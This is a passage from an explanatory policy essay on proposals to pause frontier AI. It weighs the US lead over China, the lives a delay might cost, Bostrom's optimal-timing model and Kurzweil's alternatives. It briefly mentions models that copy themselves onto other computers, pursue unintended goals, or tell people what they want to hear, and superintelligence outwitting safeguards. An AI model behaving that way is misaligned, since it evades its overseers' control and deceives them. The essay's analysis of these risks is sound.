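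Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a company could restrain a race it was leading. Dario Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's advances also push them to go faster. He agreed with Amodei, though, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

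### How much of the lead could the United States spend?

Avi Parrack made the most detailed case for that view in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). He assumes that slowing down is wise for safety and considers only the risk to American security. He argues that the United States leads China in research by just a few months but has about nine times as much AI compute (Wang's figure is seven). More compute allows more experiments at once and more AI systems working as researchers. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

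If so, the American laboratory could slow to a little over half its full speed and still keep pace. If both sides were equally fast now, slowing to half speed would use up a six-to-nine-month lead in twelve to eighteen months. The difference matters a great deal to anyone proposing to slow down for "an extra year or two".

One reason to be wary of the 1.9 figure is that the American lead is still only a matter of months, when it should be growing quickly if American laboratories really did research almost twice as fast. One explanation is that Chinese developers gain ground by training on the outputs of American models or by stealing secrets. Parrack warns that such copying could wipe out much of the lead overnight, and wants companies to use a slower pace to improve their security. He also argues that companies might lose little time by slowing down, because haste causes setbacks such as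 the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

### The talks between the United States and China

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in mid-September that China had called the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic". Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting incidents.

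Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Opponents of a pause had led people to expect a different division, although a general call for cooperation falls far short of agreeing to foreign inspectors. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

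Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls. New American restrictions on chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Those restrictions help preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any joint limit is meant to keep it behind. An incident hotline does little to ease that suspicion, because it lets governments talk once something has gone wrong. A joint slowdown would require each government to check what the other was training before anything goes wrong.

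## What would a pause have cost, and what did Kurzweil want instead?

Ray Kurzweil expects AI to start rescuing people from old age within a few years, so he thinks even a short delay would lead to deaths. His statement gives no example or estimate for any of the fields it lists. He supplied the medical detail a year later in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In an extract, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), he predicts that by the end of the 2020s computer simulations will produce some of the key evidence on a drug's safety and effectiveness in hours rather than the years clinical trials take. He expects the resulting drugs to keep many people alive into the 2030s, when tiny robots in the bloodstream will destroy pathogens and take over the work of failing organs. He thinks medicine will largely overcome disease and ageing by the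 end of that decade.

In the Barcelona talk that LifeArchitect transcribed, Kurzweil said that a person who is careful about health can already get back as much as four months of life expectancy a year from scientific progress. Reaching longevity escape velocity would require getting back a full twelve months each year.

Even Kurzweil's own date for reaching it varies. In his 2024 book he put it at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people", but in the Barcelona talk he said 2032. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that he was still giving 2032 in the summer of 2026, and found scientists interested but far from convinced. Most work on ageing is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or early human research, and much of it aims at particular diseases.

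Kurzweil also considers AI's dangers far smaller than its benefits. He told TIME in 2024 that humanity had not encountered any risk that would "doom" it.

### What the pause would have delayed

Pause supporters replied that the letter left alone most AI research and every system already on sale. Stuart Russell, one of its best-known signatories, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread it as a ban on AI research. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that if the dangerous systems are large language models and the medical ones are something else, caution about language models need not delay the medical systems. The commenter added that this was not exactly true, because a language model might one day automate medical research.

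The reply holds for AlphaFold, a specialised DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins, and researchers at Oxford used AlphaFold to work out the shape of a malaria protein they wanted to target with a vaccine. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute, so DeepMind could have kept building successors under any limit FLI was likely to set.

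Some medical uses do depend on frontier models. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant, although patients did not report feeling significantly better. Penda built the assistant on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A pause in 2023 might have delayed that release by up to six months. Penda could have used GPT-4 in the meantime, so its patients would have missed out only on whatever GPT-4o improved.

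The same distinction applies to education and renewable energy, which Kurzweil also listed. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, announced a tutor based on GPT-4 the day OpenAI released the model. The proposed pause would not have affected the tutor. Much of the AI that forecasts wind power or searches for better battery materials is as specialised as AlphaFold.

By 2026 people who favoured slowing down could also point to a "product overhang", the gap between what existing models can do and what anyone has used them for. If closing that gap would take years, society could halt training and still gain many new benefits. Penda's experience fits this argument, because the company had to fit the assistant into its clinicians' routines and coach them in using it. But the argument hardly applies to Kurzweil's largest hope, because better products based on GPT-4 would not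 have replaced clinical trials. If simulating a human body well enough to replace them requires a much stronger general model, a halt in training would delay it.

### How many lives could six months cost?

About 60 million people die each year, so a six-month pause in AI training would lead to at most about 30 million additional deaths. This upper bound assumes that AI will one day cure every cause of death, for everyone at once, and that the pause would postpone that day by a full six months. Thirty million is 0.37 per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.6.

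Most of the assumptions overstate how many deaths the pause would have caused. Medicine can't prevent all deaths from murder and car crashes, and new treatments take years to reach poor countries. The pause would also probably delay the cure by less than six months, since most research would continue. If the delay were one month, 5 million people would die, and the pause would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Anyone who counts their lives should accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

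The assumption that a pause creates no new dangers favours the pause. If a pause handed the lead to a reckless developer, it could raise the risk of extinction, and its supporters would have no reduction in risk to weigh against the deaths.

It is harder to say whether a six-month pause could have improved safety by even 0.4 points. That depends on how large the initial risk was and how fast research was reducing it.

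### Bostrom's model of the best time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to wide attention, has modelled this trade-off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who are already alive and looks for the launch date that gives them the most years of life.

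He starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

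Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk if launched now | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
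| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little safety. If it is very fast, they do not have to wait long.

Bostrom also tried other ways of valuing the years gained. Giving less weight to the distant future lengthens many of the delays, because centuries of extra life then count for less. They shorten if he assumes that life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

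His formula also gives the lowest starting risk at which any wait is worthwhile:

p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105, and waiting makes sense only when p is above 19 per cent.

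But a death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for judging a short pause. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. He gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over the next several decades, but most will come late in that period, as today's young people grow old. With the current death rate in the formula, a short wait is worthwhile at any risk above about 6 per cent, so the model supports a six-month pause at lower levels of risk than the table shows.

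When the pause happens matters at least as much. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In several of his scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5 or 10 per cent a year before that point and by 70 per cent a year for the first few months after it. A six-month pause before that point, at the 10 per cent rate, lowers a 20 per cent risk to about 19 per cent, while a pause of less than four months just after it lowers the same risk to about 14 per cent.

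Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", counts against a pause at the level of GPT-4, for much the same reason that Amodei gave when he dismissed the 2023 proposal. But the early pause would still pass the 0.4-point test if the risk was 20 per cent and research would have cut it by 10 per cent a year. If the risk was 5 per cent, the pause would have failed the test, because the gain would have been only about a quarter of a point. Those rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the chance of extinction.

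He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. People who call for a pause may also lose credibility if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. Something like this could have happened after 2023, but in 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies still asked for the means to slow down.

Bostrom does not offer the model as a policy. He leaves future generations for later work, although including them would strongly favour caution. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that society obviously shouldn't make decisions based only on the interests of existing people. The reply was that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners or the unborn. That may describe politics accurately, but it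 is a weak defence of considering only existing people.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances and writes, at 58, that the race threatens his own chance of reaching 65. He is only twenty years younger than Kurzweil and is also thinking about his own survival, so the two disagree mainly because they differ on how dangerous AI is. Bostrom's model does imply that, other things being equal, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young should, because they are less likely to live through a delay.

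Kurzweil's medical optimism could support a longer wait. Bostrom points out that if effective treatments for ageing were coming soon without superintelligence, people could postpone it, perhaps for decades, and most of them would still be alive at the end. If Kurzweil is right about 2032, and if specialised tools can do most of the work of finding cures, he has less reason to hurry the most dangerous systems. His argument against delay is strongest if the cures depend on those systems.

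### What "a more tailored way" might have meant

Kurzweil named no measure in the statement, so his alternative has to be reconstructed from his other writing. The oldest source is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he answered Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had proposed giving up whole fields of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous things and carrying on with the rest. For example, he supported a ban on self-replicating machines that could survive in the natural environment. The same year, he joined Joy in condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

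Applied to AI in 2023, that approach might have restricted a model's ability to help design a pathogen or copy itself onto other computers, while allowing general training to continue. Developers can do some of this by removing dangerous material from the training data or teaching a model to refuse certain requests. These measures mainly address misuse by people, and they help less if the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend, which was one of FLI's main fears.

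Kurzweil recognised in 2005 that AI would be especially hard to guard against. He doubted that any purely technical safeguard would hold, because a greater intelligence would find a way round the precautions of a lesser one. His main hope was an open market in which people accepted or rejected each advance as it came. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* criticised him for describing threats and defences in detail for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not adequately for AI.

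Kurzweil cited the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements, as his credentials on safety. They came out of a conference that FLI organised in California, where more than 100 researchers and other thinkers took part. Kurzweil and FLI could both appeal to the principles because the principles set aims and mostly leave open how to reach them.

Under the Capability Caution principle, as worded in a California resolution on LegiScan, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Kurzweil has followed this forecasting advice more closely than almost anyone. Under the next principle, planning and care should be in proportion to the change that advanced AI could bring. FLI quoted that principle in the pause letter and argued that nobody was taking that care.

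The Race Avoidance principle is closer to the dispute. It says that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. It does not require them to stop, so Kurzweil could endorse it and reject the letter without contradiction. But under the principle, developers have a duty to overcome competition, whereas Kurzweil's statement gives competition as a reason not to try a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2017) had already raised a related difficulty when it opened the principle to discussion, which was that companies would have to reveal trade secrets.

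Kurzweil's fullest later account is *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), also adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He praises the Asilomar principles for discouraging races, but argues that military powers will still have strong incentives to race for superintelligence. He accepts that racing makes developers more likely to neglect safety precautions. His statement had omitted that danger, which is close to the centre of FLI's case.

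Kurzweil also doubts broad restrictions because many AI technologies have both peaceful and military uses. He gives the example of a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital and could later carry a bomb to it. He finds it "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability", partly because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. This is a fair objection to a pause, but it applies equally to a tailored rule, since developers cannot give up only a general model's dangerous abilities if they cannot separate them from the useful ones.

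Instead of a pause, Kurzweil favours research, regulation and trust in institutions. He wants people to be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He singles out work on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make a model disclose all the relevant information it has, when it might otherwise give the answers people want to hear. He welcomes the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised in 2023 to prioritise safe development. He expects early rules to contain mistakes and thinks the important thing is how quickly policymakers learn from them. He still relies on the market to reward beneficial systems, and considers better human government the most important protection.

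Much of what Kurzweil proposes is compatible with the regulation FLI asked for, but he sets no condition under which a developer should wait. He admits that people will be unable to understand most decisions of a superintelligent system even when it explains them, much as the best human Go player could not fully follow the explanations of a far stronger program. If the research he recommends were unfinished in 2029, when he expects AI to match human intelligence, a laboratory following his proposals could still go ahead.

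He may see less need for such a rule because he does not regard AI as separate from humanity. In the 2024 extract, he writes that AI will reflect human values because in an important sense it "will *be* us". He made the same point in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (21 November 2026), describing putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". His remarks there are about merging with AI and do not mention a slowdown, although Amodei had called for a slowdown two months earlier.
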